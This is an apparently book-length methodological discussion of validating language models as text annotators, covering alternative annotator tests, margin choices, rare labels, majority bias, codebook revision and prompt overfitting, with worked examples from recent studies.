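Researchers now use the test to justify letting a model label data or grade other models. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) studied patterns in the internal activity of language models and had GPT-5 mini decide whether each pattern reflected the meaning of a text or its grammatical form. Three graduate students coded 58 of them. The students' average κ was only 0.29 with each other, but 0.44 with the model. With ε = 0.1, the model won against all three students.

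This is good evidence that the model was a better choice than a fourth student. If errors were independent and both categories equally common, the two κ values would imply that each student was right about 77% of the time and the model about 91%. But the same values could arise if the students made many careless mistakes and also shared a misreading with the model. When people agree this little, Calderon and colleagues advise using a small ε and more texts than usual, and 58 texts is near the bottom of their normal range.

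On a second task, with 29 patterns, three people and the model agreed perfectly, so every comparison was a tie. Shafran and colleagues report a winning rate of 1.0, but the t formula cannot be used because the standard deviation is zero. An exact calculation gives a p-value of 0.047 for each person, because a model that did worse than a person on 10% of patterns and never did better would still tie on all 29 about 4.7% of the time. This is above the corrected threshold of 0.027, so even perfect agreement on 29 patterns is not enough to pass at ε = 0.1.

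*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested how models handle questions that contain false assumptions, using Gemini 3 Flash to grade the answers. To check its grades, three graduate students scored answers to 74 ordinary questions and 72 with a false assumption. With ε = 0.15, Gemini won all six comparisons, and the paper concludes that it outperformed the students in every case.

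The test does not support that conclusion. On the ordinary questions, the model and the third student both had an advantage probability of 0.892, so each did better than the other on 8 questions. The model won only because of ε. The published figures imply that with ε = 0, the model would have done significantly better than a student in only one of the six comparisons. Calderon and colleagues recommend setting ε to 0 when the claim is that a model outperforms people.

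### The choice of ε

In the original experiment, nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3. All the recommended values lie between these two, so the choice of ε can decide whether a model passes. In the worked example, the winning rate is 0 if ε is 0.1, 2/3 if it is 0.15 and 1 if it is 0.2. With the same labels, the model would fail if Anna, Ben and Carla were crowd workers and pass if they were students or experts.

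Calderon and colleagues reply that any margin can be valid if researchers justify it, and they list the cost of coding and the consequences of mistakes among the possible reasons. They give experts the largest margin because experts are expensive and reliable. But saving money does not make a wrong label less harmful to the analysis, and studies that hire experts often do so because mistakes matter, which is a reason for a smaller margin.

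If people disagree with each other on 20% of passages, an ε of 0.15 lets the model disagree with them on up to 35%. The margin that Omar and colleagues later proposed allows only 23%.

Trying many models and prompts also raises the chance that an unsuitable one passes. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* tested 5,787 combinations, about 56 for each of 103 scoring criteria. Only 42% of the combinations passed, but at least one passed for 90 of the criteria (87%). The correction within each test covers the comparisons with different people, not the number of combinations tried. If 56 unsuitable combinations each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 94% of the time. The real risk is lower because similar models make similar mistakes. A researcher can avoid it by choosing a combination on one set of texts and testing it on another.

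### Too few coders, or unreliable ones

The t-test treats the texts, but not the people, as a random sample, so beating two of three people is weak evidence of how the model would compare with a fourth. One unusual coder can also have a large effect. In the study of false assumptions, the second student's advantage probability was only 0.403 on one set of questions, because the model's grades were closer to the other two students' than the second student's were on 43 of 72 answers. The model easily beat that student, whose grades also made up half the reference for the other two comparisons.

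Calderon and colleagues recommend using more human coders where possible. They also suggest giving better coders more weight in both the alignment scores and the winning rate. If only one expert is available, they suggest hiring less qualified coders and testing whether the model matches the expert more closely than those coders do. This test treats the expert's labels as the standard, so the result depends heavily on the expert's accuracy. Very weak coders would also make almost any model look good.

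Unreliable coders are a problem for the ordinary test too. On the WAX dataset, crowd workers agreed on which of 16 relations applied only 33% of the time, and GPT-4o passed even though it matched their majority label on 38% of items. When there are many categories and people code inconsistently, the model and the left-out coder often both fail to match anyone, and these ties help the model stay within the margin.

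The test can be defended on the grounds that it is meant to judge whether a model can replace a human annotator. If the alternative is another crowd worker of the same quality, a slightly better model is preferable, even if its labels are poor.

A researcher could misuse the test by recruiting weak coders so that the model passes. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report human–human agreement, describe the coders and publish their labels.

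### Rare labels

Suppose 5 of 100 passages mention inheritance tax. Anna, Ben and Carla find all five, and a model answers "no" for every passage. The model does worse than each person on 5 passages and ties on the other 95. With ε = 0.1, the comparison with each person gives t = −2.28 and p of about 0.012, so the model wins against all three. It passes the test even though it found none of the mentions and its κ with each person is 0.

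On SummEval, Mistral gave 97% of summaries the top score for consistency. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with the experts', but it was the only model to pass for consistency, because the experts also gave most summaries the top score.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and propose weighting each text by the inverse of how common its majority label is. The five passages that mention inheritance tax then count as much as the other 95 together. The difference between each person and the model rises from 0.05 to 0.50, and the model fails the test. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because half the weight rests on five passages. By their formula, the 100 weighted passages give only about as much precision as 19 equally weighted ones.

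Another solution is to replace the text-by-text comparison with a chance-corrected coefficient for the whole sample, as Almaghout and colleagues did when they adapted the leave-one-out design. If the model's labels replace Anna's in the inheritance tax example, α falls from 1.00 to 0.48, which makes the failure obvious.

### Data sets with many coders

The original test compares the model with individual coders, so it requires a record of who assigned each label and enough texts coded by each person. Crowdsourced data often lack this record or contain only a few labels from each worker. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of their 20 data sets did not meet these requirements.

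Their version, AltRA-Test, does not use the coders' identities. On each bootstrap draw, it picks three human labels for every sampled text, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares α before and after. In simulations where the same people coded every text, the two tests wrongly accepted models that were worse than people at the same rate, but AltRA-Test accepted more of the models that were better. Its advantage was largest in small samples, perhaps because it pools all the coders instead of testing them one by one.

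Images with known correct labels provided a check of the test on real data. People labeled them correctly 94% of the time on average. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate, 8 passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This supports the test for tasks with clear answers and reliable coders, but it cannot show how well the test works when the right label is a matter of interpretation.

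### Majority and minority readings

Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the best possible average advantage probability, ρ = 1, if it always predicts the majority label. If Anna chose the majority label, she and the model tie. If she chose another label, at least as many people chose the majority label as chose hers. Leaving Anna out removes one vote from her label, so the model matches more of the remaining people than she does. For ratings, the best prediction is the average.

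A model can therefore get a perfect score while leaving out every minority reading. Suppose 70% of careful readers see an insult in each of a set of posts and 30% do not, and neither group is mistaken. The ideal model under this measure labels every post an insult. If the 30% belong to a group that the posts target, the labels will leave out the judgements that may matter most.

Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts that a single person flags, or to coders from the affected group. Either way, the researcher must decide in advance whose reading deserves more weight. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of coders with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed the test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. They propose running the test separately within each group, which requires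 at least three labels per text from every group. When group membership is unknown, they recommend an equivalence test instead.

The preference for the majority matters little when a researcher needs one label per passage, for example to count mentions of taxes, because the researcher would usually choose the majority's reading anyway. It can be a flaw in a study of how different people understand the same passage, because a model that passes the standard test may remove the disagreement the study needs.

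## Revising the codebook and prompt from disagreements

When a model agrees with human coders less than they agree with each other, the passages it codes differently often show why. Teams of human coders have long refined their codebooks by discussing passages they disagree on and then coding again. Researchers now do the same with a model as one of the coders.

### One revision round

Suppose a researcher wants to test a codebook before Anna, Ben and a model use it to code thousands of passages for mentions of taxes.

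1. All three separately code the same 60 passages. The model adds a sentence or two of reasons to each label.
2. The researcher computes agreement for each category and each pair of coders.
3. Anna and Ben read every passage on which anyone disagreed, along with the model's reasons.
4. For each of these passages, they decide who or what was wrong.
5. They change the instructions where new wording could prevent the same disagreement.
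6. They save the new version and record what changed and why.
7. All three code again, preferably on new passages.

Step 4 takes the most judgement. Suppose the model labels a congestion charge as a tax because drivers in the city cannot avoid it, while Anna and Ben call it a fee for using the road. The codebook counts levies but excludes fees for a particular service, so it supports either answer, and the researcher has to decide which the study needs. In another passage, the model counts a passport fee, which the codebook plainly excludes. In a third, Anna missed a fuel duty near the end of a long paragraph. Only the congestion charge reveals a gap in the rules. Adding a sentence to the codebook after every disagreement would soon make it long and harder to apply.

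The pattern of disagreements can be as informative as any single disagreement. Fang and colleagues compared a model's scores for how specific students' goals were with expert scores for ten conversations. Krippendorff's α was only 0.222. The model differed from the experts on seven conversations, and each time it scored the goal one point too high. It justified one of these scores by calling the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", although the scale covers only specificity. The first prompt had asked for a specificity score from 0 to 2 without including the scoring rules, so the model had to use its own criteria for a good goal. After several revisions, α on the same ten conversations was 0.894.

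Fang and colleagues recommend a log with the date, prompt version and agreement figures for each round. They also recommend a separate record of every corrected human label, with the old label, the new one and the reason. Tai and Li log the old and new wording of each rule, the error it targets and the effect they expect. Writing down the expected effect in advance helps prevent the common mistake of crediting a rule for an unrelated improvement. If the team adds a rule about congestion charges and agreement rises only on passages about tariffs, the rule hasn't worked, even though the overall figure has improved. The log should also include the model version and its settings.

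### Reading the model's reasons

Chew and colleagues described an early form of this cycle in 2023, using GPT-3.5. Before comparing the model with people, they had it code 100 of Donald Trump's tweets for 13 yes-or-no categories and give a reason for each label. They then made two checks that need no human labels. They read the reasons, and they tested whether the model's share of yes answers differed significantly from half, on the theory that the model would guess if it did not understand a category.

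The test flagged hashtags, @ signs, words in capitals and references to an individual, the four categories that later had the lowest agreement with human labels. For hashtags, Gwet's AC1 was 0.18 between the model and a person but 0.96 between two people. But the test is crude. It would pass a model that answered "no" to every tweet, and it would have flagged the two human coders on references to an individual, because they found them in 42 and 41 of the 100 tweets, which is close to half.

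The reasons were more useful. Some showed that the model had applied a category too broadly. It counted the Secretary of Homeland Security as part of Trump's immediate family because she belonged to his "political family". Others showed that it had applied a category too narrowly, as when it did not count Florida Highway Patrol troopers as police. A few revealed mistakes by the two human coders. One had not counted Melania Trump as family, and both had missed that a tweet about DACA, a programme for immigrants who arrived as children, concerned immigration.

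These errors need different remedies. The model often coded texts as "references an individual" because it treated any group as several individuals, and adding a sentence to the codebook might prevent that. The hashtag errors probably came from the way GPT-3.5 splits text into fragments, which makes single characters hard for it to detect. No definition would help much with that, but an ordinary text search finds every hashtag.

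A model's stated reason may not describe how it arrived at its label, so Chew and colleagues treat reasons only as an aid to human reviewers. To test whether a clause in the codebook or prompt caused a disagreement, a researcher can change the clause and have the model code the same texts again. If the labels stay the same, the clause was probably not the cause.

Rewriting can also change a rule by accident. The original codebook for Trump's tweets said, under "family", that a reference to a family member also counts as a yes for "individual". The revised version says only that "a family reference to an individual" should get a yes, which turns a note about "individual" into a rule about "family". The change probably did little harm, but readers can spot it only because Chew and colleagues published both versions side by side.

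### Three things that can change

A revision round can change the written definition, the rest of the prompt, or the human coders' understanding of the category. A better definition should help new human coders as well as the model. The rest of the prompt, which includes the order of the instructions, the answer format and any request for reasons, affects only the model. The human coders' understanding can change whenever they discuss a passage, even if nobody writes down their conclusions.

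If the prompt and the human coders' understanding change in the same round, a rise in agreement is hard to interpret because either change could have caused it. Suppose Anna codes 100 passages, discusses the disagreements and revises some of her labels while the researcher rewrites the prompt. If the researcher keeps both prompts and both sets of labels, they can compare the model's output from each prompt with Anna's original and revised labels, making four comparisons in total.

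| | Anna's first labels | Anna's revised labels |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 78% | 86% |
| Second prompt | 80% | 88% |

Agreement rose from 78% to 88%. The new prompt accounts for two percentage points of the rise, and the other eight come from passages on which Anna adopted the model's answer. If a report gave only the first and last figures, readers might credit the new prompt with the whole rise.

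Anna may have been right to change her mind, particularly if she had overlooked some fuel duties. She may also have deferred to the model on doubtful passages because its reasons were fluent and she had never written down her own. Either way, her revised labels are no longer independent of the model. A better test is to have a new coder apply the revised codebook to passages that nobody has discussed.

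### Three rounds on ten interview segments

*Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives* (Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small project in which both the researchers and the model changed how they coded. The researchers had interviews with 104 adults about the lasting effects of taking part in the arts, and wanted to find segments about meaningful relationships that grew out of a shared interest in the arts. Two researchers and GPT-4o, now outdated, coded the same ten segments over three rounds.

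In the first round, the model applied the code to a segment that both researchers had missed, in which someone recalled a friendship with the school janitor based on a shared love of poetry. The researchers' definition referred to connections formed in youth arts programmes, and they disagreed at first about whether a friendship with a janitor should count. After reading the model's explanation, they widened the definition to any bond formed or deepened through the arts.

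In the second round, the model rejected a segment about two mentors who bonded over a passion for arts mentoring, because a passion for mentoring is not a passion for art. This time the researchers kept their own answer. They added arts mentoring to both the definition and the prompt, and in the third round they added an example of it to the prompt. All three coders then agreed on all ten segments.

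The researchers next coded 100 new segments separately, without further discussion, and ran the final prompt on them three times. The model's F1 ranged from 0.818 to 0.833. The published precision and recall imply that in each run it missed 6 of the 51 segments that humans had coded yes and wrongly coded 12 to 14 of the other 49 as yes. It therefore matched the human label on 80 to 82 segments, which gives a κ of 0.60 to 0.64.

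The human label was "yes" if either researcher had said yes, which makes these figures difficult to compare with human performance. Measured against this label, each researcher's precision is always 100%, because their own yes is enough to make the label yes, while the model's was 76% to 79%. The combined label also doesn't show how often the two researchers disagreed, since a segment with one yes looks the same as a segment with two. The missing benchmark is the researchers' agreement with each other on those 100 segments.

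Jiang and colleagues reviewed the remaining mismatches and found that some were plain mistakes by the model, such as counting a friendship from a soccer camp. In others, they judged the model's reasoning as sound as their own. Most of these were about what counted as "meaningful", such as whether a teacher who encourages a lonely pupil to write is a friend, or whether meeting a famous chef creates a personal connection. The three rounds had settled the questions about janitors and mentors that came up in the first ten segments, but had not settled what "meaningful", the central word in the definition, meant. Jiang and colleagues suggest that more specific terms, such as "personally significant, intimate, and lasting", might have helped.

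### An audit of the codebook

Tai and Li propose a more formal procedure for a researcher who already has human reference labels. The researcher keeps the model, prompt and settings fixed, so that any change in the results comes from the codebook. They use one set of labelled texts for diagnosis and a held-out set only to measure the effect of the revisions.

The first step is to find categories that need review. The category with the lowest F1 needs review if a bootstrap interval shows that its score is clearly below the next lowest. The category with the largest gap between precision and recall needs review if the interval for that gap excludes zero. High precision with low recall means the model uses a category too rarely, and the reverse means it uses the category too often.

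The second step is to locate the errors with a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each reference label and a column for each label the model gave. If many texts in the "assassination" row fall in the "terrorism" column, the boundary between those two categories needs attention. Leftover categories such as "other" need particular care because codebooks often define them only by what they exclude.

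In the third step, a reviewer reads five to ten texts for each error pattern and attributes each to one of four causes. The tax examples here are invented.

| Cause | What the reviewer finds | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | The written rule clearly supports the reference label | The model counts a passport fee, which the codebook excludes | Record the error and leave the codebook alone |
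| Reference-label problem | The rule supports the model, or similar texts have different reference labels | Two speeches mention the same fuel duty, but only one has a "yes" | Record the problem and leave the codebook alone |
| Codebook defect | The rules are incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but the existing concept settles the case | The definition covers all compulsory payments to a government, but one example excludes road tax | Revise the entry |
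| Substantive question | The existing concept does not settle the case | Nobody has decided whether a congestion charge is a tax | Ask experts in the subject |

Tai and Li revise an entry only if the same faulty clause explains the disagreement in most of the texts they reviewed. This rule prevents a researcher from rewriting the codebook just to reproduce doubtful labels. In the fourth step, the researcher makes the planned revisions one at a time, and in the fifth, measures each version on the held-out texts. The researcher cannot use the held-out results to make further changes.

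#### Political violence in Pakistan

Tai and Li first applied the audit to a codebook that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. The coder was Llama-3.3-70B, an older model with public weights. On 573 development texts, "other" had the lowest F1 at 0.40, and the next lowest category had 0.60. The model correctly labeled only 42% of the reports whose reference label was "other", and it labeled 30% of them "assassination".

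The texts showed that two entries were faulty. The entry for "other" defined it mostly as the label for events that did not fit elsewhere, which gave coders little basis for choosing it. The entry for "assassination" required a deliberate target, but a later sentence applied the label whenever someone found a body with bullet wounds or signs of torture. A report of an unexplained body could therefore fit both entries.

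The first revision specified that "other" applies when the report gives too little information about the attacker and the target, or when the event fits no other category, such as the explosion of an old shell. The second revision limited "assassination" to cases where the report shows that someone singled out the victim, so an unexplained body now belongs in "other".

The screening also picked out government attacks on civilians, for which precision was 0.85 and recall 0.46. Tai and Li blamed the reference labels and made no revision. They print six reports in which security forces struck suspected militants' houses or hideouts. Three are labeled as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on combatants, although the events seem nearly identical.

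Another possible explanation is that the original coders followed an unwritten convention that distinguished demolitions from air strikes. In all three reports with the civilian label, police or other forces on the ground destroyed the buildings, while in the other three, helicopters or jets attacked. Six examples can't settle the question, but they show that attributing errors is itself a form of coding, and that two careful reviewers could reach different answers. A second reviewer working independently would provide a check.

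#### Credit-claiming by national leaders

The second application used the credit-claiming codebook for leaders' statements about European summits. The four categories had similar F1 values on 172 development texts, but the model used "descriptive" too often, and 29 of the 70 statements it gave that label belonged to other categories.

The cause was the codebook's conflicting guidance on statements about the future. One clause classified statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while the general guidance allowed leaders to claim credit for things that had not happened yet. Tai and Li added two sentences that made the code depend on who gets the credit. A statement about the future is credit-claiming if it credits the speaker's own country, credit-sharing if it credits the European Union or its partners, and descriptive only if it credits nobody in particular.

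#### Results on held-out texts

The table shows F1 for the main categories on 1,045 held-out reports and 321 held-out statements.

| Category | Original codebook | Revised codebook | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: other | 0.429 | 0.535 | +0.106 (0.031 to 0.185) |
| Violence: assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 | +0.033 (−0.027 to 0.088) |
| Violence: riot | 0.725 | 0.771 | +0.046 (0.005 to 0.090) |
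| Violence: average of 12 categories | 0.731 | 0.734 | +0.003 (−0.011 to 0.017) |
| Credit: sharing | 0.589 | 0.653 | +0.064 (0.017 to 0.115) |
| Credit: claiming | 0.709 | 0.748 | +0.038 (0.000 to 0.079) |
| Credit: blame-shifting | 0.682 | 0.711 | +0.030 (0.000 to 0.101) |
| Credit: descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 | −0.018 (−0.063 to 0.023) |
| Credit: average of 4 categories | 0.651 | 0.679 | +0.029 (0.000 to 0.060) |

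The revisions reduced the errors they targeted. Coding of riots also improved, although nobody had edited the "riot" entry, because the model mislabeled fewer riots as "other". But the average for political violence hardly changed, since other categories got worse. Recall for government attacks on civilians, for instance, fell from 33% to 26%, so a researcher who counts such attacks might prefer the original codebook.

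The gain for the credit-claiming codebook also depends on the mix of statements. The held-out sample had about 100 statements from each of the three main categories, but 60.5% of the whole collection is descriptive. Recall fell by 8 points for descriptive statements and rose by 11 for credit-sharing and by 5 for the other two categories. In the whole collection, the revision would therefore lose about 0.605 × 8 = 4.8 points of accuracy on descriptive statements and gain at most 0.395 × 11 = 4.3 points on the rest. Overall accuracy would fall slightly, although the model would find more of the statements that interest the researcher.

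Better instructions and more training can solve different problems. Tai and Li compared their results with those of a model that Halterman and Keith had fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled reports. On the development texts, the fine-tuned model had a higher average F1 than Llama with the revised codebook (0.787 against 0.753), but it scored lower on "other" (0.23 against 0.57).

#### A repair that helped one model and hurt another

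Tai and Li repeated the work with a second model, Gemma-4-31B. Like Llama, it had the most trouble in political violence with "other" and with telling "other" from "assassination". The revisions written for Llama raised Gemma's F1 on held-out texts by 0.052 for "other" and 0.080 for "riot". When two models have trouble with the same categories, often on the same reports, the ambiguity probably lies in the codebook or the reference labels.

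For credit-claiming, however, the revision written for Llama barely changed Gemma's held-out results. Gemma's weakest category was credit-sharing, because it often coded statements that gave joint credit to a leader's own country and the European Union as claims of sole credit. Tai and Li therefore wrote a new clause stating that joint credit counts as sharing, even when leaders emphasise their own part, and tested it on both models.

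| Change in F1 from the new clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-sharing, held-out texts | −0.029 | +0.044 |
| Credit-claiming, held-out texts | −0.054 | +0.022 |
| Average of 4 categories, held-out texts | −0.035 | +0.018 |
| Average of 4 categories, development texts | +0.024 | −0.030 |

The clause corrected a recurring error in Gemma's labels that was absent from Llama's. Llama applied the new wording too broadly and started coding text as shared credit when the reference label was different. A team that switches models after revising its codebook should therefore measure agreement again.

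The last row of the table shows how small samples can mislead. On the 172 development texts, the clause seemed to help Llama and hurt Gemma, the opposite of what happened on the 321 held-out texts. Both development intervals included zero, so choosing between the codebooks based on those averages would have been largely a matter of chance.

The clause may also have done more than repair faulty wording. The original codebook did not say how to treat joint credit, and under Tai and Li's own scheme that gap looks closer to a substantive question. Someone had to decide what the category should cover, which can't be determined from a model's errors.

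Finding a weak category takes fewer texts than measuring whether a revision fixed it. When Tai and Li drew 20 development texts per category at random, 200 times, "other" was the weakest category in 96% of the draws. To measure the effect of a revision, they suggest using about 8 / p held-out texts from the category, where p is the share of those texts that the error affects. For an error that affects 8% of texts, that is about 100. This is a minimum, because the formula assumes that the new wording creates no new errors.

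Tai and Li take their higher F1 on held-out texts to mean only that the new wording helps that model reproduce the reference labels. Independent human coders would need to apply both versions of the codebook to determine whether the new wording also makes it clearer.

### Writing definitions for a model

An audit identifies which codebook entries to rewrite, but not how to rewrite them. *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs* (Dunivin, 2024) gives practical advice based on adapting a human codebook for GPT-4, a model that is now long outdated. The codebook had nine codes for how *New York Times* articles portrayed the scholar and activist W. E. B. Du Bois, such as whether they described him as an activist or mentioned something named after him.

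Much of the advice on revising codebooks concerns single words. A code titled "Academic Repute" applied when an academic mentioned Du Bois, but GPT-4 kept interpreting the title as his reputation as an academic. Rewriting the definition several times made no difference. Changing the title to "Out of the Mouth of Academics" greatly improved the coding, even with the original definition. Another code was renamed from "activism" to "advocacy" because GPT-4 did not code social criticism as activism, even when the definition included it.

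Tai and Li tested for this problem in their audit by replacing every category name with a code such as L001 and leaving the definitions unchanged. On the development texts, the F1 for "riot" rose from 0.67 to 0.80, which suggests that the model's usual sense of the word had interfered with its use of the definition. The F1 for "other" fell from 0.40 to 0.24, so the model had been relying partly on the name for information that the definition should have supplied.

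Dunivin makes several further recommendations:

- Move a clause that the model ignores nearer the start of the definition.
- Say what to do rather than what not to do, where possible.
- Use words such as "explicit" and "implicit" to control how far the model reads between the lines.
- Keep the task description short.
- Ask about one code at a time.
- Ask for the reasons before the label.

Only the last two changes, using one prompt per code and asking for reasons, have supporting figures. On 111 passages, GPT-4's mean κ with the human labels was 0.68 when it handled one code per prompt and gave reasons. It was 0.59 with one code per prompt but no reasons, 0.60 with reasons but the whole codebook in one prompt, and 0.46 with the whole codebook and no reasons. Later evidence on asking for reasons is more mixed. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning often lowered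 performance. Many current models also reason before answering without being told to, so the instruction has less to add.

The rest of the advice comes from trial and error. Dunivin reports that some revisions did not improve the coding of the passages that prompted them, and others fixed those passages but led GPT-4 to miscode some it had previously coded correctly. A researcher should therefore recode the whole development sample after each change.

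Revisions made for a model can also widen a concept. Dunivin's original code, "activism", covered taking part in efforts to change society. The revised code, "advocacy", also covers criticism and discussion of social problems. People who had coded under the old definition would have to check their labels against the new one, or some of their disagreement with the model would come from the change in definition.

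### Codebooks rewritten from successful reasoning

Reading disagreements by hand is slow. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a largely automatic alternative on eight rating tasks, including scoring essays, translations, short stories and chatbot answers. As is common, the data sets contained human scores but no record of why people gave them.

1. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, scores each text up to 16 times under the original codebook and writes out its reasoning each time.
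2. The researchers keep the first piece of reasoning that ends in the same score as the human one and discard the rest.
3. For each score level, a model summarises ten of these pieces of reasoning into step-by-step instructions.
4. It also extracts short criticisms from 50 pieces per level, such as a lack of coherent plot. The researchers group similar criticisms together, and a model uses the most typical ones to write a fuller description of each score.

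In the original codebook for story complexity, a score of 2 meant a "somewhat simple" story with "few elaborate elements". The new version adds that the elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected, and the rater must now identify characters, events and themes before judging how well they fit together.

Zhang and colleagues then gave both versions to Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, and compared the models' scores with human scores on held-out texts. They mainly used Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two raters rank the texts and is 1 when the rankings are identical. Averaged over the four models and eight tasks, τ rose from 0.316 to 0.361 with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and to 0.341 with gpt-oss-120b's. With DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, τ increased on all eight tasks, but the increase was statistically significant on only three.

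Whether new instructions or new score descriptions helped more depended on what the original codebook lacked. For the factual accuracy of chatbot answers, new instructions raised τ from 0.354 to 0.374, while new score descriptions raised it only to 0.359. For the factual consistency of news summaries, new instructions made almost no difference (0.166 to 0.168), while new score descriptions raised τ to 0.185.

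The gains were modest, and agreement remained low. The models' typical error was still about 1.3 points after the revision. On three of the five data sets, the researchers had dropped texts on which the human scores varied widely, so the results provide little evidence about the hardest cases.

Agreement among the models also rose, from an average intraclass correlation of 0.580 to 0.621. The main exception was story engagement, where agreement among the models fell from 0.883 to 0.810 while their τ with people rose from 0.303 to 0.380. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vague original codebook had let the models rely on a shared bias, which would explain both changes.

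This method selects reasoning that leads to the human score, so the new codebook can include the raters' habits as well as their rules. If the raters were harsh on short essays, reasoning that penalised short essays would be selected more often, and the new score descriptions might include the penalty. Agreement would then rise on held-out essays scored by the same raters, even if essay length had nothing to do with the concept. A researcher should read the new codebook line by line before using it, because it may contain rules that nobody chose. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people also agree better when they use the refined versions.

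## Convergence over rounds and when to stop

When researchers stop revising a prompt, they often justify it by reporting that model–human agreement has "converged", meaning that it has levelled off over successive rounds. To describe convergence, they have to give the level of agreement, how much it changed in the last few rounds, and the sample used to measure both.

Suppose a researcher revises the tax prompt over five rounds. With each version, the model codes the 80 development passages and a large set of passages that nobody uses for revision. Anna and Ben's κ is 0.78 on both sets. The model's κ with Anna might look like this.

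| Round | Development passages | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

In round 4, the model passes the human level on the development passages and is still improving, but it has levelled off well below that level on the other passages. The development score can keep rising through overfitting, because the researcher can always add a rule for one more passage the model got wrong, even if no similar passage exists anywhere else.

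Model–human agreement can plateau without reaching the level of human–human agreement. It can level off at 0.70, for example, because the model cannot apply the rules, because the human labels depend on unwritten conventions, or because this way of revising no longer produces useful changes. It can also keep rising past the human level, since human–human agreement is not a strict ceiling.

### Agents that revised a prompt for tutoring sessions

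Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, recorded agreement over many rounds. They studied conversations between students in a university mathematics course and a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Each session received three labels:

- Intent: the student wanted an answer, wanted to understand, or wanted something else.
- Topic: the question was conceptual or procedural.
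- Follow-up: the student engaged with the hints, escalated by demanding more direct help, or switched to an unrelated problem.

Two research assistants coded 80 sessions independently after two training meetings. The first author then discussed each disagreement with them and set a consensus label.

Three software agents, Codex, Claude Code and a Gemini agent, did most of the prompt revision. In each agent, a language model writes and runs computer code. All three started from the same minimal prompt. In every round, an agent used GPT-5.2 to code the 80 sessions, computed κ against the consensus labels, studied the disagreements and rewrote the prompt, and a researcher reviewed the changes. Ten rounds cost $7 or $8 per agent.

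Overall κ rose from about 0.70 to 0.93 for Codex and Gemini and to 0.91 for Claude Code, but it was measured on the same 80 sessions the agents had been studying. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a four-fold cross-validation, in which each agent developed a prompt on 60 sessions and tested it on the other 20, with a different group of 20 held out each time.

| Agent | Development κ | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Mean of the four |
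|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Claude Code | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gemini | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The gain was more than 0.20 on the development sample but only 0.02 to 0.08 on held-out sessions. The choice of sessions affected κ more than the choice of agent did. Averaged over the three agents, κ ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across the four groups of sessions, while the agents' means differed by only 0.06.

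Even the best agent's gain is uncertain. The standard deviation of Codex's four scores is 0.12, so the standard error of its mean is roughly 0.06. Codex was also the best of three agents. The preprint's abstract gives the standard deviation as 0.08, but that is Claude Code's figure. Cross-validation tested twelve newly written prompts, so it estimates how well such prompts usually do, but the prompt that scored 0.93 has no held-out score.

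#### Two kinds of regression

Further rounds sometimes made agreement worse. Chen and colleagues call one such pattern over-correction. Codex revised a prompt for Gemini 3 Pro to make the model check for "other" first, and added many rules for spotting attempts to trick the chatbot. The model then put genuine requests for help in "other", and κ fell from 0.85 to 0.78. Codex partly reversed the change in the next version, and κ recovered.

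A simpler rule had failed the same way in an earlier trial with Claude Code. The rule was to code any request containing "prove" or "show that" as a wish to understand, because proofs require understanding. The model therefore coded a student's request that way when the student had typed "prove 2+2=4 for me".

The other pattern is unstable output. In one revision of a prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Codex shortened the text to save money, and many answers no longer had the required format. κ fell from 0.86 to 0.60, and the number of sessions whose labels the evaluation program could read fell from 39 to 7 of 80. Neither κ could be that high if unreadable answers counted as mismatches, so both must come from the readable sessions alone, which were fewer than half the total even when κ was 0.86. Researchers should report how many texts each coefficient covers.

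#### The rule about confusion

Revising the prompt also revealed a rule that the human coders followed but had not written down. Students often typed "I don't know" or "I'm stuck". The first prompt treated this as possible escalation, while the coders consistently treated it as engagement, because a student who admits confusion is still working on the problem. In the earlier trial, adding this rule raised κ for follow-up from 0.64 to 0.73. The rule belongs in the codebook as well as the prompt.

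All three agents later adopted similar rules, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the pattern is genuine. But the agents all studied the same 80 sessions and had the codebook. The preprint's definition of "engage" already includes confusion, so if the agents received that version, they may have taken the rule from the codebook rather than found it in the sessions.

### The claim to match human coders

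According to the preprint's abstract, the best held-out κ matched human reliability at 0.78. However, that human figure is for intent alone. Across all three labels, human reliability was 0.89, compared with the model's 0.78.

| Coder (development sample) | Intent | Topic | Follow-up | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human with the other | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Codex's best prompt | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
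| Gemini's best prompt | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Claude Code's best prompt | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

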